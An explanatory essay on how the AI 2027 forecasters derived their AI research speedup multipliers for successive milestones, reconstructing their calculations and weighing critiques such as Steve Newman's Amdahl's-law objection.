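# How the AI 2027 authors arrived at their AI research speedup multipliers

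## What the multipliers measure and how the forecast uses them

The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 until it far exceeds humans at every cognitive task. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of the company's AI research. According to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland is a forecaster with a strong competitive record. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

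*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the story's five research supplements, covers the period between an AI that has mastered the coding side of AI research and an AI that is far better than people at everything. It gives this period, called takeoff, a median length of about one year, with wide error margins, assuming that the coding AI arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power available for training does not grow afterwards. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that human researchers working without AI would need more than a century to make the same progress. They get from a century to a year by applying four multipliers, 5, 25, 250 and 2,000, which express how much faster AI research goes once a company has reached each of four milestones.

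### The four milestones

A superhuman coder (SC) does the coding work of AI research as well as the company's best coder, but faster and with little enough compute that the company can run many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland require that the company be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute budget, and that each agent finish coding tasks on average 30 times faster than the company's best coder. Coding here includes implementing experiments, but not thinking them up or deciding which to run first. The 30x speedup refers to how long tasks take, so an agent that finishes in fewer steps need not write or "think" 30 times faster than a person. The agents must also be versatile enough to match other top coders with different specialities. The 5% is roughly the share of compute that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI companies to spend on automating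 research by the time SC arrives. For the number of human researchers, they use a projection that ignores automation, because otherwise a company could get closer to the milestone by firing researchers.

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard, including 30x speed and 30x copies, for the whole job of the best human AI researcher. The main addition is research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The authors give a 15% chance that the first SC will already be a SAR, because coding may be the last skill to develop.

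A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is better than the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the company's median researcher. The gap is measured on a logarithmic scale, so doubling it squares the ratio. If the best researcher's labour were worth three times the median researcher's, a SIAR's labour would be worth nine times the best researcher's. The definition also includes the phrase "2 doublings more", which would give twelve in this example, but the authors' later calculation squares the ratio. The 30x speed and 30x copies still apply.

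Artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends the idea to every cognitive task. The AI must again surpass the best human professional by twice the gap between the median and the best, but that gap is measured across a whole field rather than within one company, as it is for the SIAR.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Median human-only time to the next milestone | Published median calendar time to the next milestone |
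|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of 0) | 0.3 years |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| ASI | 2,000 | – | – |

Human-only time is how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help and on fixed hardware. The ranges around these medians are very wide. For the last gap, the authors' 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

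### The progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by comparing two versions of the same project. In one, the leading company works as normal, using its AI systems to speed up algorithmic progress, meaning progress at turning compute into capabilities. In the other, the company may not use AI for this purpose. Neither version may increase its compute by more than a token amount, which they put at perhaps 1%. The progress multiplier is the number of weeks of work without AI that would equal one week with it, so at a multiplier of 5, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it.

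Researchers in the without-AI project may still generate synthetic data with a model or run experiments on one, as long as the model plays what the authors call a static role and does not improve the research process itself. The human workforce in the comparison is always OpenBrain's, projected forward on historical growth trends, even when the multiplier is for another company. Otherwise, a company could raise its multiplier by firing its researchers, without any change in its AI. The authors concede that this arrangement is inelegant and invite suggestions for a better one.

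The definition is also harder to apply to high multipliers, such as 2,000, than to low ones, such as 5. A multiplier of 100 means that research that would take unaided humans a century takes a year. But an advanced enough AI would presumably make some discoveries that unaided humans never would, and for those the ratio is infinite. The authors raise this problem and say they are unsure how to handle it.

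### Labour, overall progress and diminishing returns

The multiplier measures the speedup of the whole research process, including the time a company spends waiting for experiments to run. It is therefore usually much smaller than the labour speedup, which is how much faster people or AIs complete their own tasks. For example, the SC's agents are by definition 30 times faster than the best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that, with the extra copies and higher skill, the coding part of research would go about 100 times faster, but they give the SC a multiplier of only 5. In the story, OpenBrain's first SC amounts to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30x speed. Multiplying these gives the labour of 1.5 million top coders, but algorithmic progress in the story speeds up only 4x.

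The multiplier measures the speedup in algorithmic progress, not in overall AI progress, which also depends on growing compute. Researchers often combine algorithms and compute into one quantity called effective compute. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a model trained on twice the compute with algorithms that need half as much compute for the same performance, which makes the effective scale-up fourfold. The AI Futures Project attributes about half of current AI progress to algorithms and half to compute. If AI speeds up the algorithmic half tenfold while compute keeps growing at its usual rate, overall progress goes about five times faster (5.5 times, to be exact). Scott Alexander makes the same conversion in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. The takeoff forecast doesn't need this conversion because it holds training compute fixed and looks only at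 software.

A multiplier compares research with and without AI at the same stage of progress, where both face the same diminishing returns. A multiplier of 100 therefore does not mean that AI software improves 100 times faster than it did last year, or that it keeps up any particular pace. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year with ordinary human research. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would at first halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after another five to ten years, the AI-assisted project would hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days, and the halvings would stop.

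Lifland gave a more extreme case in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. An AI with a multiplier of a million might make very little progress if algorithms were already close to the limits of efficiency, though the same AI would speed up research enormously if someone brought it back to the present. He said that the authors had made a related mistake in their separate timelines forecast, which covers the years before the SC. They had assumed that a twofold multiplier would double the rate of software progress over calendar time, without accounting for the easier discoveries being used up.

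Lifland argued that the takeoff forecast avoids this mistake because it first estimates how long unaided humans would need to cross a given gap, starting from where the AI starts, and only then divides by the multiplier. The human-only time includes the effect of diminishing returns, which is part of why it grows from 4 years to 19 and then to 95. The argument seems right, but it still requires estimating how fast returns diminish, now as part of the human-only times. Kokotajlo and Lifland use an explicit formula to do this for the later two gaps. For the gap from SC to SAR, they say they rely on their intuitions about the time required.

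### From multipliers to calendar time

The simulation handles one gap between milestones at a time. It draws a human-only time from the authors' distribution for that gap, starts the multiplier at the earlier milestone's value, and raises it to the later milestone's value as the work proceeds. It divides each stretch of human-only time by the multiplier at that point, then adds up the results to get the calendar time for the gap. Many draws give a range of calendar times. The multipliers do not vary between draws, and the authors list uncertainty about them among the things they had no time to model.

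The multiplier rises exponentially, so equal steps of progress raise it by equal factors. Halfway from SAR to SIAR, for instance, it is about 79, the geometric mean of 25 and 250, rather than their ordinary average of about 138.

The authors describe this procedure in words. The formula below is a reconstruction from their description, and the calculations that follow from it are not theirs. Let H be the human-only time for a gap, and a and b the multipliers at its two ends. When a fraction x of the work is complete, the multiplier is a(b/a)^x, and the next small slice of work, which would take humans H dx, takes H dx divided by that multiplier. Summing over all the slices from x = 0 to x = 1 gives the calendar time T:

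T = (H/a)(1 − a/b)/ln(b/a)

For the step from SAR to SIAR, H is 19 years, a is 25 and b is 250. At a constant multiplier of 25, the step would take 19/25 = 0.76 years. Multiplying by (1 − a/b), which is 0.9, gives 0.684 years, and dividing that by ln 10, about 2.303, gives 0.297 years, or roughly three and a half months. This matches the published median of 0.3 years. T is proportional to H, so putting the median human-only time into the formula gives the median calendar time.

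The multiplier's effective average over this step is 19/0.297, or about 64. That is well below the midpoint between its starting and final values because the project spends most of its time while the multiplier is still low. The first half of the work takes nearly twelve weeks and the second half takes less than four.

The other two gaps help check the reconstruction. From SIAR to ASI, with H = 95, a = 250 and b = 2,000, the formula gives 0.16 years, which matches the published figure. From SC to SAR, with H = 4, a = 5 and b = 25, it gives 0.40 years, against a published median of 0.3. The discrepancy comes from the 15% chance that this gap takes no time, which lowers the median human-only time to about 3.4 years and the calendar time to about 0.34 years.

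Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the multiplier is interpolated "over time", which could mean that it rises exponentially with calendar time instead of with the share of the work completed. In that case, the step from SAR to SIAR would take 0.19 years and the step from SIAR to ASI 0.11. Neither figure matches the published medians, so the simulation very probably uses the share of the work completed, as described above.

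The three medians add up to about 0.8 years, while the published median date for ASI, April 2028, is thirteen months after the SC. These figures can both hold because the distributions have long upper tails, and the median of a sum of such distributions tends to exceed the sum of their medians.

### The forecast and the story

Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast informed the spacing of the scenario's milestones relative to one another, but otherwise mainly explained the authors' reasoning. He said they finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts later than some of the other supplements, and made few changes to the story because changing its takeoff speed would have required a lot of rewriting. Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* says the supplements turn a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution", which might suggest a larger role for the models, with the authors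 building them first and then writing the scenario from their results.

The published dates fit this description. The story and the forecast both put the SC in March 2027, a date assumed in the forecast, and the SIAR in November 2027. The SAR arrives in August 2027 in the story, one month after the forecast median of July. ASI arrives in December 2027, four months before the forecast median. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that they kept adjusting their forecasts after fixing the story's progression, and that their uncertainty is so large that the story's dates are nearly as plausible as their medians.

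The multipliers in the story follow a similar path to those in the forecast but don't match them exactly. In the story, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress runs at 1.5 times the unaided rate in early 2026, 3 times in January 2027, 4 times in March, when the first superhuman coder (SC) arrives, 10 times in June, 25 times in August and about 50 times in September.

The authors did not calculate most of the plot, so a reader who rejects the 25x or the 250x has not found a mistake in a calculation behind it. The multipliers matter because the authors use them to explain, in numbers, why they think a takeoff of about a year is plausible.

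Kokotajlo and Lifland say that each of them chose some of the parameters, and that they did not have time to estimate every one independently. They say the forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's view, in so far as it represents one person's. In December 2025, when they replaced the forecast with a new model, they added a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty". They think relying on judgment is unavoidable because there is not enough evidence to forecast the speed of takeoff by extrapolation alone.

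## The 5x for a superhuman coder: a product of guessed factors

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the first multiplier by listing the ways very fast, cheap coding would help AI research, guessing a range for each, and multiplying the ranges. The result was 5.8, which they lowered to 5. They used no survey or interview for this number, unlike the 25x and the 250x.

### Why 100x faster coding gives much less than 100x faster research

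The authors divide AI software research into two kinds of work. Experiment selection means thinking up experiments, deciding which to run first, and interpreting the results. Experiment implementation means coding, running and monitoring the experiments. The authors expect AI to master implementation first, because coding data is plentiful and it is easier to check whether code works than whether an experiment was worth running. The superhuman coder (SC) matches the best humans at implementation. In the case they consider most likely, elite human scientists still decide what to investigate and manage large teams of AI agents that carry out their plans.

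The authors also describe a typical month at an AI company. Most of the company's compute goes to one large training run. Several teams share the rest, and each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to test and debug its code. Ideas that work at the smallest scale move up to the next, and the best end up in the large run. The chips are rarely idle, because one team's experiments run while another team writes code or studies its results.

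An SC would speed up coding roughly 100x, removing nearly all the coding time from this cycle. But researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, analyse and discuss the results, and agree on what to try next. The authors don't expect an SC to speed up those parts much.

Because the chips are already busy, the company has to get more out of them to benefit from faster coding, and most of the authors' factors describe ways of doing that. If the chips stood idle whenever someone was coding, faster coding would let the company run more experiments. The calculation doesn't use the 100x figure, and the authors would presumably have guessed much the same ranges if they had assumed that coding would go 50 or 500 times faster.

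### The five factors

The largest factor is flexible prioritization. Companies divide their chips among several projects, even when some matter more than others, because concentrating on one brings poor returns. The authors imagine a top team that normally gets 20% of the compute. Giving it all the compute, five times as much, would make it only about 1.5 times faster, since the chips would be mostly idle while the team was coding. With an SC, the next experiment is ready soon after the last one finishes, so the team could go about five times faster. The authors guess that being able to concentrate compute would speed up research as a whole by 1.5x to 3x.

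AI 2027 doesn't explain how a fivefold gain for one team becomes a gain of 1.5x to 3x for the company, but a simple case shows what it would take. Suppose that five projects of equal size take turns using all the chips instead of sharing them. Each goes five times faster for a fifth of the time, so the company completes no more work than before. It gains only if it keeps the chips on its most valuable project, and the gain is then the ratio of that project's value to the average. On this reading, which is not from AI 2027, the range of 1.5 to 3 means that the best available project is worth 1.5 to 3 times the average one, and that the company can replace each project it finishes with one just as valuable. The simple case leaves out the further gain if quick results from one project help to plan the next. The company also has to know which project is best, and with a superhuman coder that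 is still mostly the job of the human scientists.

The next factor is smaller experiments, estimated at 1.2x to 2x. When code is easy to produce, teams can put more effort into redesigning experiments to use less compute. The company can also shift towards research that needs little compute, such as building elaborate scaffolds (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks). The authors concede that some kinds of research lose most of their value when experiments shrink.

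They give the same range, 1.2x to 2x, for reducing waste. SCs could check every experiment for bugs before it starts and watch it as it runs. The authors say that in 2025 even medium-sized experiments at frontier companies commonly ran overnight with nobody watching. An SC could stop an experiment as soon as the result was clear, and could also rewrite code so that the same experiment used the chips more efficiently.

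Experiments could also become fancier, multiplying the speedup by another 1.1 to 1.5. With far more code behind it, each experiment could test several variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations for its result.

The last factor, lack of diversity, is a penalty of 0.8x to 1x. SCs are copies of one another, so they may share blind spots. An SC that is stuck can't get a fresh perspective from another SC, though it can still ask the human staff.

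The table gives the geometric midpoint of each range, which is the square root of its two ends multiplied together.

| Factor | Authors' range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| All five multiplied | 1.9 to 18 | 5.8 |

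The product of the midpoints matches the authors' 5.8x. They write that they used "four" estimates, but without the diversity penalty the product would be 6.5x, so they must have used all five.

The authors then list reasons the true number could be higher or lower. SCs might help in ways missing from the list, such as building richer and more demanding training environments, and would help somewhat with experiment selection, which the calculation leaves out. Both would raise the number. It would be lower if there are bottlenecks they haven't thought of, or if the time people need for thinking and planning becomes a limit earlier than the authors expect. They also found that extending the same technique to the next milestone gives an implausibly high 417x. They settled on 5x and wrote that it was "just a guess" that could be far off in either direction.

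The technique's failure at the next milestone seems to deserve more weight than they gave it. They reduced 5.8 to 5, a cut of about 14%, which is small if one reason for it is that the technique gives results they don't believe.

### How much the guesses can support

The authors cite no measurement for any of the five factors and openly present the ranges as guesses, with phrases such as "maybe" and "I'd guess". The nearest thing to outside evidence is Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked about a company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. That company has automated all of its research, so its gains should if anything be larger than those from an SC.

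The researchers discussed several of the same savings and disagreed about their size. One view was that allocating compute better would gain little, because companies already optimize their use of chips heavily, especially for large experiments. One researcher expected large gains from fixing poor communication and misaligned incentives inside companies, but also thought that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that companies already run despite these problems. If that is right, flexible prioritization is worth less than the authors suppose, because the best projects already get their compute.

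The interviews suggest that a company loses little time to bugs in large experiments, because teams have usually tried the code at a smaller scale first. Small experiments would benefit more from having fewer bugs, but they mainly take up coding time, so catching their bugs would save little compute. One researcher thought the gain would be significant if "bugs" included well-coded experiments designed around a misguided question, though avoiding those takes research taste as well as coding skill.

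The researchers were more optimistic about small experiments. Coding time usually limits these, so a company with very fast coders could test many more ideas at small scale. But some techniques work only with larger models. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that relied on small experiments could have discarded it.

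Interviews with five people the interviewers already knew aren't enough to establish the size of any factor, and the interviewees were giving opinions too. Still, some of them expected particular savings to be close to nothing, while all four of the authors' speedup ranges start above 1, which would mean no speedup.

#### The width of the interval

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 90% interval of 3.4x to 10x around their 5.8x. This is narrower than it should be because they combined the ranges in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Unless the user links the draws, a high value for one factor is as likely to be multiplied by a low value for another as by a high one, so many of the errors cancel out.

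Treating each range as an independent 90% interval on a logarithmic scale reproduces the published interval. In natural logarithms, the half-widths of the five ranges are 0.35, 0.26, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.11. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.54 here, or a factor of about 1.7 either way. Dividing and multiplying 5.8 by this factor gives 3.4 and 10.

If the errors were perfectly correlated, the half-widths would add up to 1.12, a factor of about 3.1 in either direction, and the interval would run from 1.9 to 18. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of factors, it would run from about 2.4 to 14.

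Some correlation is likely because flexible prioritization, smaller experiments and less waste all depend on how far coding labour can make up for scarce compute. If coding labour is a poor substitute, all three will be lower than the authors guessed. The same two people also made all five guesses, and they may have been too optimistic or too cautious throughout. The authors say that the interval covers only the uncertainty within their model and that their real uncertainty is larger. None of this affects their simulation, which holds the SC's multiplier at 5.

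#### Overlapping factors

Overlap between the factors is a different problem, because it would lower the central estimate as well as change the interval. Smaller experiments, less waste and fancier experiments are all ways to get more information from the same compute, and the boundaries between them aren't always clear. If an SC stops an experiment halfway because the result is clear, the saving counts as both less waste and a smaller experiment. Some of the savings may also conflict, since an experiment that tests more variables at once often needs to be larger.

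If smaller experiments and less waste were entirely the same saving, the authors would have counted it twice, and the total would be 3.8x instead of 5.8x. If fancier experiments were also part of that saving, the total would be 2.9x. Complete overlap is unlikely, because checking code for bugs is different from choosing a smaller model to test. But some overlap seems hard to avoid, and the authors did not correct for it.

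They report a sign from the Forethought interviews that multiplying separate guesses may exaggerate the total. The interviewees estimated speedups from separate effects, including reliable debugging, better prioritization, and smaller and fancier experiments. Multiplied together, these came to about 14x on average (as a log-mean), while their direct estimates of the total averaged about 5x. The direct question was about all AI progress, including progress from growing compute, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. But if multiplying exaggerated the SC's multiplier by the same ratio, the 5.8x would fall to about 2.1x.

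### The Amdahl's law objection

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction p of the time goes to tasks that become s times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose that coding takes half the time in a research project and becomes 100 times faster. The project then becomes 1.98 times faster, and even infinitely fast coding would make it only 2 times faster. For a 100x coding speedup to make the project 5 times faster, coding would have to take up about 81% of the time.

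Kokotajlo and Lifland answer a simple version of the objection, in which some task takes 10% of researchers' time, AI can't speed it up, and research therefore can't go more than 10 times faster. They reply that the speed of today's tasks doesn't limit the whole process, because AI can change which experiments get done. They imagine an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at implementing them. Even if implementation takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, research could go more than twice as fast, because each experiment would be worth more. They argue that, in general, an AI that chooses experiments N times as valuable multiplies progress by N, whatever happens to the rest of the process.

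This reply is right that Amdahl's law limits only how many experiments a company does, while progress also depends on how much it learns from each. But the AI in the reply's example is the opposite of an SC, which excels at implementation and leaves most of the choosing to people. In their median case, the authors expect the first SC to have research taste at only the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's researchers, so it would not choose better experiments than the elite scientists it works for.

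The only part of the reply that applies to the superhuman coder is therefore that good implementation can also make an experiment more valuable, by avoiding bugs or testing more variables. The factors for less waste and fancier experiments cover this, and their midpoints multiply to about 2. The rest of the 5.8x must come from smaller experiments and flexible prioritization.

#### Newman's exchange with the authors

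The software engineer Steve Newman made a more careful version of the objection in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (April 2025). He argued that AI research involves many activities, including cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. Progress is therefore not simply the product of experiment speed and experiment quality, in his view. In his experience, Amdahl's law often begins to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast. He also expected skill at choosing experiments to arrive well after skill at implementing them. In the comments, he gave the example of an AI that helps enormously with 190 out of 200 activities but hardly at all with the other ten. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster.

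Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Newman had misread the milestones. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) includes whatever tasks would otherwise hold research back. The ten awkward activities would then go 30 times faster as well, and Newman's limit would rise from 100x to 3,000x. Greenblatt thought that any serious limit would have to come from compute. (He also thought that the authors' multipliers were too high, though he considered their human-only times somewhat too long.)

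Greenblatt's argument works for the SAR because its definition leaves no research task to humans, while the SC's definition covers only engineering. Greenblatt accepted that the variety of research tasks matters for the SC, but doubted that it would change the overall forecast much. He suggested that Newman's real objections might be to the human-only time from SC to SAR or to the size of the SC's multiplier, and Newman agreed that this described his view fairly well.

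Kokotajlo sided with Greenblatt and said that the forecast already accounted for such bottlenecks, though he stressed how uncertain it was. In a reply under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Lifland called Newman's objection more sophisticated than the one the forecast had addressed, but disagreed about the order in which AI would acquire skills. He argued that coding tasks that take a person months are often vague, and that it is hard to tell whether the work is going well until the end. An AI that can do them must therefore have learned much of the judgment that other kinds of research require, so he expected research taste to follow coding fairly soon.

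If he is right, an SC would help somewhat with selection from the start, which is one of the authors' reasons for thinking 5.8x might be too low. Even an agent with taste at the 25th percentile could make routine decisions for its managers. Any estimate of how much that would add would be another guess, and the authors didn't give one.

In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew his claim that the law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone. But he noted that the SC's abilities cover only engineering, so the argument that changed his mind about the later milestones doesn't remove the problem for the 5x. He still found the very high multipliers hard to accept, and asked for a full account of the activities involved in making a new model. Lifland said he had spent some time early in the project thinking through the sub-tasks of AI research,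 but had found it less useful than thinking at a higher level.

Newman returned to the 5x in *When Decades Become Days*, a post on his blog Second Thoughts. He pointed out that engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, so automating 80% of their work would require AI with a much wider range of skills. Even that would fall well short of a 5x speedup in research, because progress also depends on compute and data. He argued that to reach 5x, AI would have to automate much more than 80% of AI research or bring some other advantage, such as better research taste.

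This is a good argument against getting 5x out of saved labour. It is weaker against the authors' estimate, which relies on the SC getting more from each unit of compute. Newman's critique doesn't show that 5x is impossible, but it does mean that the whole number depends on the factors for which the authors have no measurements.

#### Slower companies and busier scientists

Greenblatt and Lifland's argument for large gains from fully automating AI research doesn't carry over well to the 5x, which covers only coding. They argue in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that if a company with fewer researchers and less time to work, but the same total compute, would make much less algorithmic progress, then a company with an army of automated researchers should make much more. But in the example where coding takes half the time, making coding 100 times slower would make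 the whole project about 50 times slower, while making it 100 times faster would only double the project's speed. The model that replaced the forecast in December 2025 includes a ceiling on the gains from coding alone.

The human scientists can also direct only a limited amount of research. If smaller experiments and less waste mainly let a company run more experiments on the same chips, their midpoints imply 2.4 times as many. People would still have to choose most of these experiments and interpret the results. If they now spend a quarter of their time choosing experiments, they could easily keep up once the SC had taken over the coding. If they now spend more than about 42% of their time on it, they could not keep up even by doing nothing else, unless the SC also did some of the choosing.

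## The 25x for a superhuman AI researcher: two estimates built from factors

Kokotajlo and Lifland made three estimates of the progress multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In Method 1 they extended the list of factors behind the 5x, which gave 417x. In Method 2 they imagined a company whose staff work 30 times faster on the same chips, then corrected for the ways a SAR differs from such a company, which gave 26x. In Method 3 they used Forethought's interviews, which gave 24x. They set Method 1 aside and chose 25x because they considered Methods 2 and 3 more reliable and found, to their surprise, that the two results nearly agreed.

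They expect OpenBrain to have the equivalent of about 10 million H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023) in 2027. With 5% of that, they think it could run 200,000 copies of an automated researcher, which would do the work of 50,000 of the best human researchers, each working 30 times faster than normal. The copies also choose the experiments, so the company no longer has to wait for people to decide what to try. Its supply of chips stays the same, though, and they use both methods to guess how much more research all this labour could get out of those chips.

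### Method 1 and its 417x

The authors began Method 1 by listing the ways a SAR would speed up research beyond what a superhuman coder (SC) already does. The midpoints in the table are again geometric and are not from the authors.

| Factor added for the SAR | Authors' range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Experiment design, debugging and early stopping | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
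| Smaller experiments, part II | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Even fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.3 to 1 | 0.55 |
| Better research taste through quantity | 2 to 8 | 4.00 |
| Better research taste through quality | 1.5 to 5 | 2.74 |
| All seven multiplied | 3.3 to 1,620 | 74 |

They then multiplied by the SC's own progress multiplier and published a result of 417x, with a 90% interval of 130x to 1,900x. They probably used the unrounded multiplier of 5.8, which would give about 430x, rather than 5, which would give 368x. The only reason they give for rejecting the result is that it "feels too high".

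The 5x comes from the same technique, and we can estimate how far off it might be by assuming that 25x is right. The 417x would then be about 17 times too high. It comes from twelve factors, five for the SC and seven for the SAR, so an average overestimate of 26% per factor would explain the error. The same correction would reduce the product of the SC's five factors from 5.8 to 1.8. If the authors instead exaggerated large effects more than small ones, in proportion to their logarithms, the SC's multiplier would be about 2.6. A commenter on the AI blog Interconnects, who defended the scenario's logic, also thought the SC's multiplier too high and expected "more like 3x".

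The best reply is that most of the error could be in the two research-taste factors. The SC's calculation doesn't use them, so its 5.8x is unaffected if the whole error is there. The taste factors' midpoints multiply to 11, more than the other five SAR factors combined. They are also the most speculative, since nobody has seen what happens when a company puts hundreds of times more thought into choosing its experiments. The SC's factors concern more familiar things, such as catching bugs and stopping failed runs.

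However, removing both taste factors still leaves about 34x, which is already above 25x, even though research taste is the main thing that distinguishes a SAR from an SC. To reach 25x by correcting only the taste factors, the authors would have to assume that better taste slows research by about a quarter. The gap between 34x and 25x is small compared with the uncertainty, but any speedup from taste would widen it. If taste were worth even 2x, the total would be 67x.

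Some of the error therefore seems to be in the other factors, which largely repeat the SC's. Flexible prioritization, smaller experiments and fancier experiments are on both lists, and debugging and early stopping are very similar to "less waste" on the SC's list. Together, the two sets of savings imply that a company with SARs gets 80 times as much progress from each chip, before counting any change in taste or diversity. The authors may have exaggerated the savings only in the SAR's list, since the SC would already have made the easy ones. So the 417x weakens the case for the 5x but doesn't refute it.

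### Method 2: the same staff, 30 times faster

Method 2 begins with a company that replaces every researcher and engineer with a digital copy who finishes tasks 30 times faster. The chips don't get any faster, so each copy has only a thirtieth as much compute for each task as a person has now. The authors therefore estimate how fast people would make progress with a thirtieth of their compute, and multiply that by 30.

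They relied on two informal polls. On Twitter, 185 people answered a question about how much faster their research would go with 10 times as much compute. About 26% chose less than 20% faster, 37% chose more than twice as fast, and the rest chose something in between. The median is therefore between 1.2x and 2x, and interpolating on a logarithmic scale puts it at about 1.7x. Six AI safety researchers answered the same question in a Slack poll, and their median answer was 1.18x.

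The Slack poll also asked about having a tenth as much compute, which is closer to what Method 2 needs. The median answer was 0.6, meaning that research would go at 60% of its current speed. Five people replied, but the authors count six answers because one person answered separately for theoretical research (unaffected) and empirical research (half as fast). The other four said a little under 0.5, 0.2, 0.75 to 0.9, and 0.5 to 0.9.

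The authors lowered the figure from 0.6 to 0.4 because they thought the Slack respondents' work needed less compute than that of the people on Twitter, whose work might need less than research at frontier companies. Lowering it seems right, and the size of the change is less arbitrary than it looks, because frontier AI research is mostly empirical and the Slack median would be 0.5 without the answer about theory. But 0.4 is still the authors' guess, and their summary table is wrong to attribute it to "a survey", since neither poll produced that number.

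The answers are easier to compare as exponents. If progress is proportional to compute raised to some power, an exponent of 0 means compute makes no difference, and an exponent of 1 means halving compute halves progress.

| Source | Change in compute | Speed of research | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter poll | 10 times more | about 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Slack poll | 10 times more | 1.18 | 0.07 |
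| Slack poll | a tenth | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Authors' adjusted figure | a tenth | 0.4 | 0.40 |

#### An error in the arithmetic

AI 2027 extrapolates from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth by assuming that the exponent stays the same. It gives the result of its formula, 0.4^(log10 30), as 0.22, but the correct value is 0.26. Multiplying 0.26 by 30 gives 7.8x for the faster staff, compared with 7x in AI 2027.

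The error is small and may have improved the estimate. The Slack respondents thought that 10 times more compute would speed them up by only 18%, but that losing nine tenths of their compute would slow them down by 40%. This suggests that compute matters more as it gets scarcer. If so, the cut from a tenth to a thirtieth would slow research more than a constant exponent implies. An exponent of about 0.54 for that last cut would give 0.22.

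Treating faster staff as staff with less compute also makes their position look better than it is. A researcher who loses nine tenths of her chips can still run a small experiment overnight. If she instead works 10 times faster, the same experiment takes the equivalent of 10 nights for her. Spreading it over more chips helps only up to a point, because the steps of a training run have to happen one after another. The polls were about how much compute people had, so the answers probably don't reflect how much longer every experiment would seem to faster staff.

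On the other hand, AIs don't need to sleep or take breaks. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say this could make them effectively 60 or 100 times faster than people. Lifland would therefore raise the 7x to about 10x. Kokotajlo would keep it at 7x, because working around the clock is less valuable than thinking faster and because the poll covered only a tenfold cut. Their formula would give 12x at 60 times the speed and 16x at 100 times.

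### From 7x to 26x

A company with SARs also has 30 times as many workers as it had human researchers. The authors brainstormed what the extra workers could do and estimated that they add another 3x (90% interval 1.5x to 6x). Like SCs, these workers could watch experiments and stop them early. They could also put 30 times more thought into designing each experiment and interpreting its results, and could pursue research that needs few expensive experiments, such as machine learning theory or interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models).

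The Slack answers may already include some of this. Someone imagining work with a tenth of the compute presumably assumes they would design experiments more carefully and give up on bad ones sooner. Extra workers would save more compute in these ways, but the easiest savings would be gone. Combining the two steps gives a 21-fold research speedup from 900 times as much labour (30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast).

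#### The survey of eight researchers

The next correction is for skill, because every SAR is as good as the best researcher, while the digital copies are only as good as the people they replace. To estimate the size of this correction, the authors surveyed eight friends between November 2024 and March 2025, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The authors paraphrase their question as how much faster research would go "if everyone in your company was as good as the best", compared with everyone being as good as the company's median. The median answer was 6.25x, higher than the 4x the authors had guessed before seeing the answers.

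They couldn't use the 6.25x directly, because a real company isn't made up entirely of median researchers. It already employs its best people, so it has already gained part of the 6.25x. The authors estimate that it has gained half. On a logarithmic scale, half of 6.25x is its square root, 2.5x, and they give this a 90% interval of 1.25x to 5x. (Their table describes the step as "halving" the survey result, which would ordinarily mean dividing by two and would give 3.1x.)

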